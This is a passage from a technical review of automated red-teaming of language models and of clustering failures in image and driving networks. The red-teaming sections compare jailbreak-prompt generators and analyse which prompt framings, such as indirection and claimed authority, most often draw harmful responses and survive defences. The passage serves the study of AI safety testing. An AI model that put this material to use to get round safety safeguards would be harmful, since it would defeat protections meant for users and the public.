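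The gain in variety is not surprising, because Hong and colleagues measured it with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, the same two measures they had rewarded. DeepHyperion had a similar advantage when its developers scored it on the axes it had searched.

Rainbow Teaming, from the same year, took the other main approach. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a quality-diversity search that fills a grid of prompt styles and topics, as DeepHyperion does with its feature map. The grid keeps the search from collapsing onto one cell but also limits it to the styles and topics its designers chose.

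Later work has built on both ideas. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which trains models in three roles together, reuses the Self-BLEU and embedding penalties but compares each new prompt only with earlier successful ones. CoFiBreak first rewards coverage of a list of strategies, then variety of content that doesn't depend on the subject. It found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the strongest competing method, but it can't add new strategies to its fixed list.

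A novelty reward can also ruin training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) first trained generators without one. The successful prompts of the best trained generators were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. They then added a reward for prompts that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. With one combination of settings, the generator succeeded slightly less often on the goals used in training but more often on new goals, and its successful prompts were more varied than the untrained model's. With the settings that had worked best without the reward, training collapsed and the generator found very few failures.

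Each result comes from a single run, and Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that better tuning might prevent the collapse. Their reward compares each prompt with the fixed set but not with the generator's other recent prompts, so a generator that repeated one unusual prompt would still receive it.

### Near-total repetition at a 94% success rate

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) avoids the incentive to repeat one prompt because the generator learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its score, rather than to maximize the average score. In the earlier example, it should write the prompts that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 in 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of cases.

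Standard GFlowNet training needs an estimate of the sum of the scores of all possible prompts, and Kwon and colleagues argue that errors in this estimate make training unstable and cause collapse anyway. Their Stable-GFlowNet compares two prompts at a time, so the sum cancels out. A prompt that scores twice as high as another should be twice as likely. The method also ignores pairs whose scores barely differ and filters out gibberish, which the classifier sometimes scores as moderately harmful.

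Each generator wrote 1,024 prompts for a small target model. "Unique attacks" are clusters of successful prompts with similar embeddings. The table shows averages over three trials. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Jailbreak-R1 is a larger model that was used as published, without training on this target.

| Generator | Success rate | Unique attacks | Successes per unique attack | Self-BLEU |
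|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, success reward only | 91.7% | 3.0 | 313 | – |
| PPO with novelty reward | 36.8% | 4.0 | 94 | – |
| Standard GFlowNet | 93.8% | 17.7 | 54 | 0.98 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134.0 | 7 | 0.64 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75.3 | 1 | 0.07 |

The standard GFlowNet succeeded about as often as the stable one, but its prompts were nearly identical (Self-BLEU 0.98). With the novelty reward, PPO had less than half as many successes and found one more unique attack, a much worse result than Hong and colleagues reported. Kwon and colleagues tested the novelty reward as a baseline for their own method, with different models, so their results may understate how well it works.

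Stable-GFlowNet's attacks are still far more repetitive than Jailbreak-R1's, as measured by Self-BLEU. Stable-GFlowNet finds more unique attacks partly because it has about 13 times as many successes to cluster. A tester who can run thousands of prompts may prefer it, but one who can read only 79 failures may learn more from Jailbreak-R1's.

Kwon and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on clustering, in which they trained the target to refuse one generator's prompts and then tested it with another's. After training on the standard GFlowNet's prompts, the target still failed on 22.5% of the stable version's. After training on the stable version's prompts, it failed on only 0.03% of the standard one's. This suggests that the stable version had found most of the weaknesses that the standard one had found, and others too. The trained target's general knowledge scores hardly changed,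 but they don't measure whether it had started to refuse harmless requests.

### How the clustering method changes the count

Kwon and colleagues' main count uses greedy clustering, which typically takes prompts one at a time and starts a new cluster when a prompt is not similar enough to any existing one. They repeated the count with HDBSCAN and with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for tightly connected groups in a network of similar prompts. The counts appear to come from a single set of 1,024 prompts per generator.

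| Generator | Successful prompts | Greedy | HDBSCAN | Louvain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model shown examples | 29 | 23 | 3 | 21 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 5 | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 | 88 |

Stable-GFlowNet ranks first with all three methods, but the other rankings change. The standard GFlowNet is last by greedy clustering and second by HDBSCAN, while Jailbreak-R1 drops from 78 clusters by greedy clustering to 8 by HDBSCAN. Jailbreak-R1's successes are nearly all different, so HDBSCAN treats most of them as noise. Clustering each image test generator's failures separately penalizes variety in the same way.

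The number of clusters also depends on the number of successes. If Stable-GFlowNet's 976 successes were spread evenly over its 107 greedy clusters, a random 79 of them would fall into about 57 clusters, compared with 78 for Jailbreak-R1. An uneven spread would give fewer than 57.

Rainbow Teaming's results are hard to judge because Kwon and colleagues give its success rate as 66% in their main results, but 38 successes in 1,024 is about 4%. The lower figure is probably right, since they call the success rate low in their discussion.

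The count is much smaller when attacks are grouped by type of harm, which the classifier that judged the responses also labels. Stable-GFlowNet's successful attacks covered seven types, as did Jailbreak-R1's, while the standard GFlowNet's covered four. Violent crime was the most common type for every generator, so the 134 unique attacks probably include many variations on one subject.

### When does the narrowing begin?

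Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked the loss of variety over three training runs. The generator wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests from a public benchmark and was rewarded only for success. Each run had 24 generator updates, and after every two, the target had one update that taught it to refuse prompts that had worked.

After each generator update, Tava had the generator write eight prompts for each of 26 other requests and measured the average embedding distance between prompts for the same request. It divided this distance by the untrained generator's to get the fraction of diversity retained, and set 0.75 as the threshold for a clear reduction. Comparing only prompts for the same request avoids the problem that CoFiBreak raises.

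Variety did not fall immediately. It rose to 1.41 after the first update in one run and to 1.66 after the second in another. It first dropped below 0.75 after 12, 10 and 11 updates in the three runs, but it fluctuated, and the loss was clear and lasting only from updates 22, 22 and 20. At the final checks, variety was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the generator's first prompt succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

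Part of the fall occurred because the prompts grew longer during training, and longer prompts tend to have closer embeddings. Comparing only prompts of similar length raised the final values to about 0.7, still a fall of more than a quarter. Tava also stopped the runs after seeing that the measure had fallen, so the stated uncertainty may be too small.

The generator was still producing different prompts after the drop in distance, as only 13% to 21% of the final prompts for the same request were near-duplicates. Tava also had software assign each successful prompt to one of seven families of strategy. Over the first three updates, the largest family had 53% of the successes. Over the last three, a different family had 63%. The Gini–Simpson index, which measures diversity across families, fell from about 0.66 to 0.56, or 15%, while the distance fell by 37% to 39%, so much of the narrowing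 happened within families. The runs also ended differently, with one family making up 79% of the successes in one run and only 32% in another.

### Does updating the target keep the tests varied?

A target that learns to refuse old prompts might push the generator towards new ones. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by comparing three versions of the same training. One updated the target as before, one left it fixed, and one updated it but halved the generator's learning rate, which controls how much the generator's weights change at each step.

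| | Target updated | Target fixed | Target updated, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 generator updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diversity retained after 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Prompts that succeed after 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Updating the target delayed the narrowing by about six generator updates but didn't prevent it. By the end, the versions with an updated and a fixed target had narrowed by nearly the same amount. Halving the learning rate delayed the narrowing further and reduced it, but that generator succeeded less often.

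The six-update delay is weak evidence because each version ran only once. The three runs in the earlier study also updated the target, and they first fell below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates, about when the run with the fixed target did. But after 12 updates they had retained 0.70 to 0.76, compared with 0.50 for the fixed target, so updating the target probably does slow the loss. The updates to the target were small, and training it more thoroughly might have a larger effect.

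The narrowing probably happens because the generator is rewarded only for success, and the successful prompts are already a narrow group. In all 72 updates in the earlier runs, the successful prompts were closer together than the full set. New prompts that resembled an earlier success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than others, and this advantage was about the same just after a target update as at other times. By the last four updates, 83% to 88% of the prompts written for the updated target began with the same four words, up from 7% to 16% earlier. Tava did not test the explanation directly by changing the reward to see whether the narrowing would stop.

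A measure of wording would have detected almost none of this, because the overlap in three-word sequences between prompts for the same request stayed nearly constant. A shared four-word opening adds only two such sequences, very little in a prompt of perhaps 50 words. The standard GFlowNet scored high on Self-BLEU because its prompts were close to verbatim copies, but a generator that keeps rewording one idea can still score low.

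### Approximating distinct failures in research agents

EMBERS, the tool for testing deep research systems, looks for wrong answers rather than harmful ones. It starts with a question the system has answered correctly three times in a row. It then rewrites the question, or one of the system's own search queries, in a way that should not change the correct answer, and records a failure if the system's answer becomes wrong.

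The nine rewriting rules target weaknesses that the researchers found by reading 384 failed runs and sorting them into nine types of defect. About 66% of the failures began when the system broke the question into smaller ones, 24% during the web search and 10% in the final reasoning. One rule, for example, replaces a name with an indirect description, and another adds true but irrelevant background.

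*EMBERS* labels each rewritten input with its original seed question and the last rule applied to it, because research agents write free text, which leaves no pairs of true and predicted classes to count. If the agent still answers a rewritten question correctly, the tool keeps that question for further rewriting only when the run took more steps than any earlier run with the same label. The researchers favored longer runs because failed runs in their study averaged 19.9 steps and correct ones 15.2.

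The labels are much finer than the defects they stand for. One test setting had 400 seed questions and nine rules, which allows 3,600 labels, while the manual study found nine types of defect. The labels can also be too coarse, because they record only the last rule applied and because one rule can rewrite the same question in several ways.

In the same testing time, EMBERS found 3.21 times as many failures as its strongest rival. Its developers caution that more failures do not necessarily mean more distinct defects. Sorting a sample of each tool's failures into the nine types by hand would show how much of the lead comes from variety.

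## Are failures concentrated in a few regions or scattered widely?

A generator that keeps producing the same failure may be stuck, or it may have found nearly every kind of failure there is. If a digit classifier fails only on thin 5s, a generator that produces 500 thin 5s has found every kind of failure, but it has missed two kinds if the classifier also fails on slanted 7s and closed-topped 4s. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers need evidence about where failures lie that doesn't depend on a single generator's search.

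A failure region is a place where most inputs fail, so finding one requires checking the inputs that the network gets right as well as its failures. Suppose a cluster contains 100 misclassified thin 5s. If the network classifies only 20 similar 5s correctly, the cluster marks a failure region. If it classifies 5,000 of them correctly, failures are rare even among thin 5s. Clustering only the failures can't distinguish these cases.

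### Many clusters of ordinary errors

Aghababaeyan and colleagues found between 85 and 187 clusters of mispredictions per classifier, which suggests that ordinary mispredictions are scattered. How scattered they are depends on the cluster sizes, which differ. The 12-layer CIFAR-10 network's 2,880 errors fell into 187 clusters, an average of about 15 each. If every cluster were that size, any ten would hold about 5% of the errors. If the ten largest had 100 errors each, they would hold 35%, and the other 177 would average about 11. Both patterns fit the published cluster count, but a tester would call the second one fairly concentrated.

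Failures can be spread very unevenly across bugs or clusters. Three bugs caused about 98% of the cxxfilt crashes, and one film review classifier made over 100 errors that fell into two or three clusters. The number of clusters can overstate how widely failures are scattered, since the best pipeline in the tests with planted causes formed about six clusters per cause.

### Mapping correct inputs too

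*TopoMap* describes a method that groups a whole dataset by the features of the inputs, without using the network under test, and then checks where on this map faults show up. The researchers needed faults with known causes, so they used DeepCrime, a tool that builds common developer mistakes into a network's training, such as a wrong learning rate or mislabelled examples. For each mistake, they took four steps:

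1. They trained the original network and the altered one 20 times each, because two runs of the same training can lead to different errors.
2. They marked a test input as an exposing input if the altered networks got it wrong more often than the original ones.
3. They ranked the clusters by their share of exposing inputs and collected them, densest first, until the altered networks did significantly worse than the originals on the collected inputs.
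4. They measured how often a random set of the same size would also have exposed the mistake.

The collected clusters contained 9% of the test inputs on average, and random sets of the same size exposed the mistake 65% of the time. Results varied a lot between the six datasets.

| Data | Clusters in the map | Test inputs collected | Random sets that also expose the mistake | Exposing inputs in the collected clusters | Exposing inputs in random sets |
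|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 90 | 2.5% | 42% | 25% | 9% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 40 | 5.0% | 74% | 57% | 48% |
| Speech recordings | 40 | 3.6% | 49% | 57% | 23% |
| News articles | 138 | 10.1% | 41% | 68% | 24% |
| Steering (Udacity) | 9 | 30.3% | 88% | 22% | 17% |
| Direction of gaze | 27 | 4.0% | 99% | 81% | 68% |

The collected clusters exposed every one of these mistakes because the researchers kept adding clusters until they did. The ranking also uses knowledge of which inputs expose the mistake, which the random sets don't have. Some of the apparent concentration therefore comes from choosing clusters after seeing which inputs expose the mistake. When the mistake was noise in the digit training data, about 1.4% of all test images exposed it, compared with 7% of those in the collected clusters. If the 90 clusters had been random groups of 111 images, about 5% of the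 images in the densest two would still have exposed it.

For other mistakes, failures are far too concentrated for chance to explain. When two digit classes overlapped in the training data, 97% of the images in the collected clusters were exposing inputs, compared with 12% of all test images. But when the mistake was a bad choice of starting weights, the shares were 53% and 45%, so failures were widely scattered. Whether failures concentrate seems to depend on the fault as well as the network.

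The steering data are weak evidence that failures are concentrated, although the researchers use them as their main illustration. It took one to five clusters to expose each altered steering network, and some of these clusters were neighbours. But the map has only nine clusters, so five is more than half. For two kinds of mistake, a wrong learning rate and a wrong number of training rounds, the collected clusters held more than half of the test images. For the gaze network, one cluster was usually enough, but almost any 4% of the images would have worked as well. The researchers say that many unrelated inputs expose mistakes in that network.

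The same clusters often exposed different mistakes. On the digits, one cluster was in the collected set for 67% of the altered networks, and 23 of the 90 clusters together exposed 92% of these networks. These clusters probably contain digits that are hard to classify, so almost any damage to the network causes errors there first. A generator that stays in one such region could reveal several developer mistakes, even though its failures all look alike.

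Concentrated damage can also be hard to detect from a network's overall accuracy. Suppose a mistake causes 20 extra errors in a cluster of 100 digits. Accuracy falls by 20 percentage points in that cluster but by only 0.2 points over all 10,000 test images, which could be mistaken for random variation between training runs. Among altered digit networks that the whole test set missed, collected clusters exposed the alteration 93% of the time, and random sets of the same size 4% of the time. The 93% may be too high, because the researchers appear to have used the same 20 runs to choose the clusters and to test them. With 90 clusters to choose from, a few will look worse by chance. On the steering map, which had nine clusters, the method exposed no altered networks that the whole test set had missed.

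### Failure rates in each cell

Zohdinasab and colleagues looked for failure regions on the feature maps that DeepHyperion fills. For each cell, they calculated the share of generated inputs that failed. They marked a cell as likely to cause failures if this share was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. The second condition excludes cells with too little evidence. With a 95% interval, a cell needs at least 8 inputs to be marked, even if all of them fail. A cell with 18 failures in 20 inputs is marked, but one with 9 in 10 is not.

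All three digit maps had several marked regions. For example, thin 5s that lean to the left were very likely to fail. Two of the car maps had a clear region. In one, the car drove close to the edge of its lane and often changed its steering angle. In the other, the car also drove close to the edge, on roads with a very sharp turn. The map of the number of turns and the sharpness of the sharpest turn had no marked cells.

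Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that features of the car's behaviour may explain failures better than features of the road. A simpler reason such features do well is that the car fails when it leaves its lane, so its average distance from the middle of the lane is already close to a measure of failure. On a map with this distance as one axis, the failure region is real, but it partly restates the definition of failure. An engineer learns less from it than from a region of thin, left-leaning 5s.

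These shares also depend on the search. DeepHyperion makes new inputs by changing the ones it has kept, which are the closest to failing, so 90% of its inputs in a cell could fail even if the network correctly classified most ordinary 5s with the same boldness and slant. The maps may therefore exaggerate the size and density of the failure regions.

### The same roads in another simulator

If a failure region reflects a weakness of the driving network, it should persist when the surroundings change a little. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) provides a test of this. The researchers trained three networks to keep a car in its lane in three simulators. BeamNG and Udacity are general-purpose simulators, and the third is a digital twin, which simulates one particular vehicle, here an electric car one-sixteenth of normal size. DeepHyperion generated more than 10,000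 roads in BeamNG and Udacity, and the researchers ran them in all three simulators. They then mapped the roads by number of turns and sharpness of the sharpest turn, and calculated the share of failures in each cell of the map.

One cell, for roads with a single turn and a curvature of 0.23, had a failure share of 1 in both general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, and 0.5 in the twin. Another, for roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, had failures in Udacity but none in BeamNG or the twin. Across whole maps, the correlation between a general-purpose simulator's failure shares and the twin's ranged from 0.34 to 0.73, so one simulator's failure shares explained between 11% and 54% of the variation in the twin's.

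The digital twin's map had roughly one or two failing cells for every ten without failures. The researchers scored how well each simulator identified the failing cells, on a scale where a perfect predictor scores 1 and a random one scores about the share of failing cells. The single simulators scored between 0.30 and 0.77, well above chance. Multiplying the two simulators' failure shares, so that a cell gets a high value only if the car fails there in both, predicted failing cells better than the best single simulator in four of six cases. Some failure regions therefore persist across simulators, but a region found in one simulator can be a product of that simulator.

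The two driving studies also disagree. Biagiola and colleagues found cells in which every road failed, while Zohdinasab and colleagues had no marked cells on almost the same two axes. The studies used different networks, and Biagiola and colleagues did not require a minimum amount of evidence per cell, so a cell with only a few roads could easily have a 100% failure rate.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) examines this on a smaller scale in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. The researchers searched for valid starting conditions that produced the worst predictions, then tested new valid conditions nearby. The worst prediction errors were higher on average around the conditions found by the search than around middling or randomly chosen ones. This shows that failures cluster locally, but it doesn't show how many clusters there are.

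### Maps of language model failures

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold of Failure* that language model failures form extended regions, which they call basins. They used the MAP-Elites search on a 25 × 25 grid. One axis is how indirect a prompt is, from a plain request to a metaphor or hypothetical story. The other is how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an expert or administrator. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes.

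Two other language models then score the response for ten kinds of harm, such as violence, fraud and malware, and the prompt's score is the highest of the ten. Munshi and colleagues count a cell as a failure if any prompt in it scores above 0.5. The search starts with 100 prompts and makes 15,000 attempts per model. The table shows the results for three models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model under test | Cells filled (of 625) | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells | Average score |
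|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 94% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 64% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0% | 0.47 |

Llama-3-8B failed almost everywhere on its map. GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly on direct prompts that claimed little authority and on prompts that claimed the most authority, though some cells in those regions were safe. GPT-5-Mini had no failing cells. The models clearly differ, but three features of the method make the shapes on the maps hard to interpret.

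A cell counts as failing if even one of its prompts succeeded, so a failing cell is not necessarily a region where most prompts succeed. Llama-3-8B's 394 filled cells received about 38 attempts each on average. If each prompt had a 5% chance of succeeding, regardless of its cell, about 86% of the cells would contain at least one success. Rare, scattered failures could therefore produce a nearly solid map. Publishing the share of successful prompts per cell, as Zohdinasab and colleagues did for digits and roads, would settle whether the failures are concentrated or scattered.

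The map also depends on the search method. PAIR, which refines one prompt repeatedly, filled 395 cells for GPT-OSS-20B but found 73 failing ones, half as many as MAP-Elites found in the 227 cells it filled. An empty cell may be one that the search never reached.

The way the axes are scored may itself create patterns. Llama-3-8B's map has narrow safe corridors at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and Munshi and colleagues suggest that the models recognise authority at distinct thresholds. The corridors may instead be rows without data, since language models often give round numbers when asked for a score. If the scorer used only multiples of 0.05, four rows of the grid would contain no prompts: 0.16 to 0.20, 0.36 to 0.40, 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.76 to 0.80. The last three lie very close to the reported corridors.

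Munshi and colleagues also tested five other models with 3,000 attempts each. The overlap between two models' maps, meaning the number of cells in both divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. All five models failed in 28 of the same cells, where independent maps of that size would share less than one. This suggests that the models have common weaknesses, but it could also happen because the same search, with the same kinds of changes to prompts, tends to fill the same cells for every model. The published counts for this comparison add up to 489 cells instead of 625, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

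They then checked whether the failing cells still failed when a defence altered or screened the prompt before the model saw it. Of Llama-3-8B's failing cells, 76.5% still failed behind a filter for improbable wording, 70% when a model paraphrased the prompt, and 27.3% when a model rewrote it to follow written principles. Munshi and colleagues conclude that no continuous defence can eliminate the basins, which is a stronger claim than the 27.3% figure suggests. The claim rests on a formula for the minimum harm score after the defence. With their own estimates, that minimum drops below zero for prompts only about 0.006 from the safe ones. Scores can't be negative, so no result at such distances could contradict the formula.

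### Adversarial examples: pockets or directions?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that adversarial examples, images with tiny changes computed to fool a network, lie in small pockets. Random changes to an image almost never hit a pocket, but almost every image has one nearby.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that failures occupy broad regions rather than isolated pockets. They started with a simple network that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the total rises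 by 3.9. That is enough to overturn a lead of 2 for the correct label, although no pixel has changed visibly. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over such distances. On this account, failure depends on the direction of the change, and everything far enough along that direction fails.

Later work mostly supported the view that failures lie along broad directions. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single pattern of small changes that made a network misclassify most of the photographs they added it to. The changed photographs often received one of a few labels, so thousands of these failures could be near-duplicates if judged by output. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Tramèr and colleagues, estimated that the adversarial directions around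 an image span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that different networks share many of them. Ilyas and colleagues gave a reason for this sharing in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A network they trained on adversarial images with the wrong labels still classified ordinary images far better than chance. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that help to predict the label, and networks trained on similar data would tend to learn the same patterns.

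Adversarial examples are widely scattered, since they lie near almost every image in the dataset, but many of the changes that produce them point in similar directions. These results concern deliberately computed changes and don't show that ordinary mispredictions follow the same directions.

### How the space and the resolution change the answer

A map can miss a failure region if it lacks one of the axes that define the region. Suppose a network fails on every 5 that is thin, leans left and has a break in its stroke, and one in ten thin, left-leaning 5s has such a break. On a map of boldness and rotation, the cell for thin, left-leaning 5s has a failure share of only 10%, so a rule like Zohdinasab and colleagues' would not mark it. On a map that also measures breaks, the cell for thin, left-leaning 5s with a break has a failure share of 100%. The map for the number of turns and the sharpest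 turn could be empty for a similar reason, since failures might depend on the order of the turns or the distance between them.

The map's resolution also affects how concentrated failures look. Suppose 40 failures lie close together and cover a block of 4 × 4 cells on a 25 × 25 map. They take up 2.6% of the map and look like one compact region. On a 5 × 5 map, the same failures fall into between one and four cells, or up to 16% of the map. On a 250 × 250 map, the block contains 1,600 cells, of which at most 40 have a failure, so the region breaks up into separate points. A cell's failure share also means little on such a fine map, because a cell with one input can only score 0% or 100%. Resolution also mattered for Knight's radar programs, where one failure region showed up only on an extremely fine grid.

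Letting a program choose the axes avoids some of the guesswork, but the resulting regions can be hard to recognise. *TopoMap* reports a study in which people saw examples from two clusters and assigned new images to one or the other. They were right 67% of the time for digits and 62% for photographs, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network trained on all the clusters was right 92% and 86% of the time on the same pairs. On the digits, TopoMap's map also differed substantially from DeepHyperion's, so two reasonable maps of one dataset can have quite different regions.

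### Estimating the clusters nobody has seen

However the failures are grouped, a set of tests probably misses some groups. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest from a limited sample, and many use a formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, now known as Chao1. It estimates the total from the rarest groups in the sample:

estimated total = groups seen + f₁² / (2 f₂),

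where f₁ is the number of groups seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose a tester's failures fall into 20 clusters, of which 8 contain one failure and 4 contain two. The estimate is 20 + 8² / (2 × 4) = 28, so about eight clusters remain unseen. A variant that works better for small samples replaces the last term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), which gives 5.6 unseen clusters and a total of about 26.

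The formula works because a sample with many groups seen only once has probably missed many others. Suppose there are N groups and each appears λ times on average in a sample. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, about N·e^(−λ) groups don't appear, N·λ·e^(−λ) appear once and N·λ²·e^(−λ)/2 appear twice. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice gives N·e^(−λ), the number of unseen groups. If some groups are rarer than others, the true number of unseen groups is larger, so Chao1 estimates a minimum.

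Chao1 can greatly underestimate the number of clusters when some are much rarer than others. The 12-layer network has 187 clusters. If all are equally common, a random sample of 171 errors should contain about 112 of them, and Chao1 correctly estimates a total of 187. If half of the clusters are ten times rarer than the others, the sample should contain about 90, and the estimate is only about 126.

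Chao1 also needs random samples, which test generators don't provide. Of the two generators from the beginning, A found 490 thin 5s and ten failures of other kinds, and B found 40 failures of 12 kinds. If A's ten other failures are all different, the small-sample formula estimates 56 kinds for A. If B has three or four failures of each kind, the formula estimates 12, because B found every kind more than once. These numbers estimate how many kinds each generator would find if it continued in the same way from the same seeds, not how many faults the network has.

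The clustering can also make the formula useless, because a density-based algorithm with a minimum cluster size of five never returns a cluster with one or two members. If a tester clusters only the generated failures, f₁ and f₂ are both 0, and the small-sample formula always estimates that no clusters are missing. Any evidence of missing clusters is in the noise points that the procedure deletes. To use this estimate, a tester has to keep those points and decide, perhaps by looking at them, which are new kinds of failure and which are unusual examples of a known one.

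## How are groups of failures used in repair and safety analysis?

Even an incomplete list of clusters can help an engineer repair a network and work out when the system around it could be dangerous. Both jobs start with finding out what the images in a cluster have in common. The most detailed examples come from work on HUDD with IEE, which supplies sensors to carmakers.

### Naming the cause

One of IEE's networks detects where a driver is looking. HUDD grouped this network's errors into clusters, and the table shows what Fahmy and colleagues concluded from inspecting some of them.

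| What the images share | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze close to the border between two directions | Too few such images in training | Label more of them and retrain |
| Eyes looking straight ahead | No class for this direction | Add a class |
| Closed eyes | No class for closed eyes | Add a class |
| Pupil barely visible because of an unlikely face position | Limited control over the simulator that drew the faces | Improve the simulator |

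The last two clusters look alike because the pupil is barely visible in both, but they need different remedies, and retraining alone would not fix either. Attaoui and colleagues therefore advise engineers to inspect the clusters before retraining, and to change the network's design if retraining doesn't help enough. If the network is still unreliable, engineers can add a different kind of sensor or a backup component.

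Attaoui and colleagues also tested how many images a person needs to see to recognize what a cluster has in common. They showed 19 PhD students random images from SAFE's clusters and asked them to pick the shared features from a list of descriptions. Each student saw 5 images from one cluster, 10 from another and 15 from a third. With 5 images, 17 of the 19 answered correctly, compared with 16 for 10 images and 14 for 15. The differences were not statistically significant, so five images seem to be about as good as fifteen.

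The extra images may even have done harm. If 10% of a cluster's images don't share its main feature, five random images will all share it 59% of the time, but fifteen will do so only 21% of the time, so someone looking for a feature common to every image is more likely to be misled by the larger set.

Real inspection is harder than this test, because an engineer has no list to choose from. Fahmy and colleagues listed risky conditions for their evaluation, but some of HUDD's clusters didn't match anything on the list. Two clusters for the head-position network contained faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images. Some clusters for the drowsiness detector contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes. These clusters were arguably the most useful, because they pointed to conditions the researchers hadn't thought of.

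### Retraining on images near a cluster

Labelling is often the expensive part of retraining, so HUDD uses the clusters to decide which new images are worth labelling:

1. Engineers collect a large set of new images without labels.
2. HUDD gives each cluster a quota, equal to 30% of the number of test errors it contains.
3. It compares the heatmaps of the new images with those of the test errors, and assigns each image to the cluster with the most similar error, starting with the closest matches. If a cluster is full, the image goes to the next closest one with space.
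4. Engineers label the chosen images.
5. HUDD copies images at random until every cluster has as many as the largest one.
6. It adds them to the original training set and continues training from the network's current weights.

The quota is necessary because every new image has a closest cluster, even if the network handles the image correctly. The 30% is a setting that depends on how many images the engineers can label.

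For the gaze network, HUDD chose 1,615 of 72,500 new images, then copied them until each of the 16 clusters had 262, for a total of 4,192. The copying is meant to give rare causes as much weight as common ones, but it can't add variety. For example, a cluster with ten test errors would get three new images, each copied about 87 times.

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two baselines that required labelling the same number of images. One retrained the network on all of a random selection, and the other kept only the images that the network got wrong. Attaoui and colleagues later ran SAFE on the same six networks. The table shows accuracy on the test images, averaged over ten runs.

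| Network's task | Before | Better baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Points on a face | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

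HUDD improved accuracy by up to 30 points, but most of that gain came from having more labelled images of any kind. For head position, HUDD gained 24.06 points and the better baseline gained 22.66. The new images added two simulated faces to the six in that network's original training images, which probably helped every method. HUDD beat the better baseline by 0.30 to 2.08 points, and SAFE beat HUDD by 0.10 to 3.94.

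Even these leads may be somewhat too large, because HUDD and SAFE choose new images that resemble the test errors, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test images. The baselines did not use the test errors to choose images. Testing on images not used in the clustering would show how much of the advantage carries over.

### Turning a cluster into a rule

An engineer looking at a cluster may notice that every head is turned to the left but miss that the light always comes from one side. SEDE is meant to prevent this by describing each cluster as a rule about simulator settings. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) applied SEDE to networks that IEE had trained mostly on simulated faces and then adjusted with real photographs.

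SEDE starts with HUDD's clusters of misclassified photographs. For each cluster, it runs three genetic searches in the simulator. The first looks for varied images that belong to the cluster, meaning that their heatmaps are no further from the cluster's most central image than those of its existing members. The second looks for images that the network fails on and that are close to those from the first search. The third looks for similar images that the network handles correctly.

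Varied images help separate causes from coincidences. If the search produced only blue-eyed faces turned by 45 degrees, a program could not determine whether the eyes or the angle caused the errors. Images that the network gets right help locate the point where failures begin.

A rule-learning program called PART then looks for settings that separate the failures from the correct results. It builds part of a decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most images into a rule, removes those images and repeats. In an example from the paper, the rules for one head-position cluster simplify to this: the network fails if the head is looking up by more than 10 degrees and is either

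- turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees, or
- turned by 13.34 to 50.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60.

PART did not find the condition about looking up because the failing and correct images both met it. SEDE adds such conditions afterwards, using the range of each remaining setting among the failing images. This can make a rule too narrow. If all the failing images happened to be lit from the left, the rule would require light from the left even if the side made no difference. An engineer who used that rule to estimate how often the danger arises would get too low a figure.

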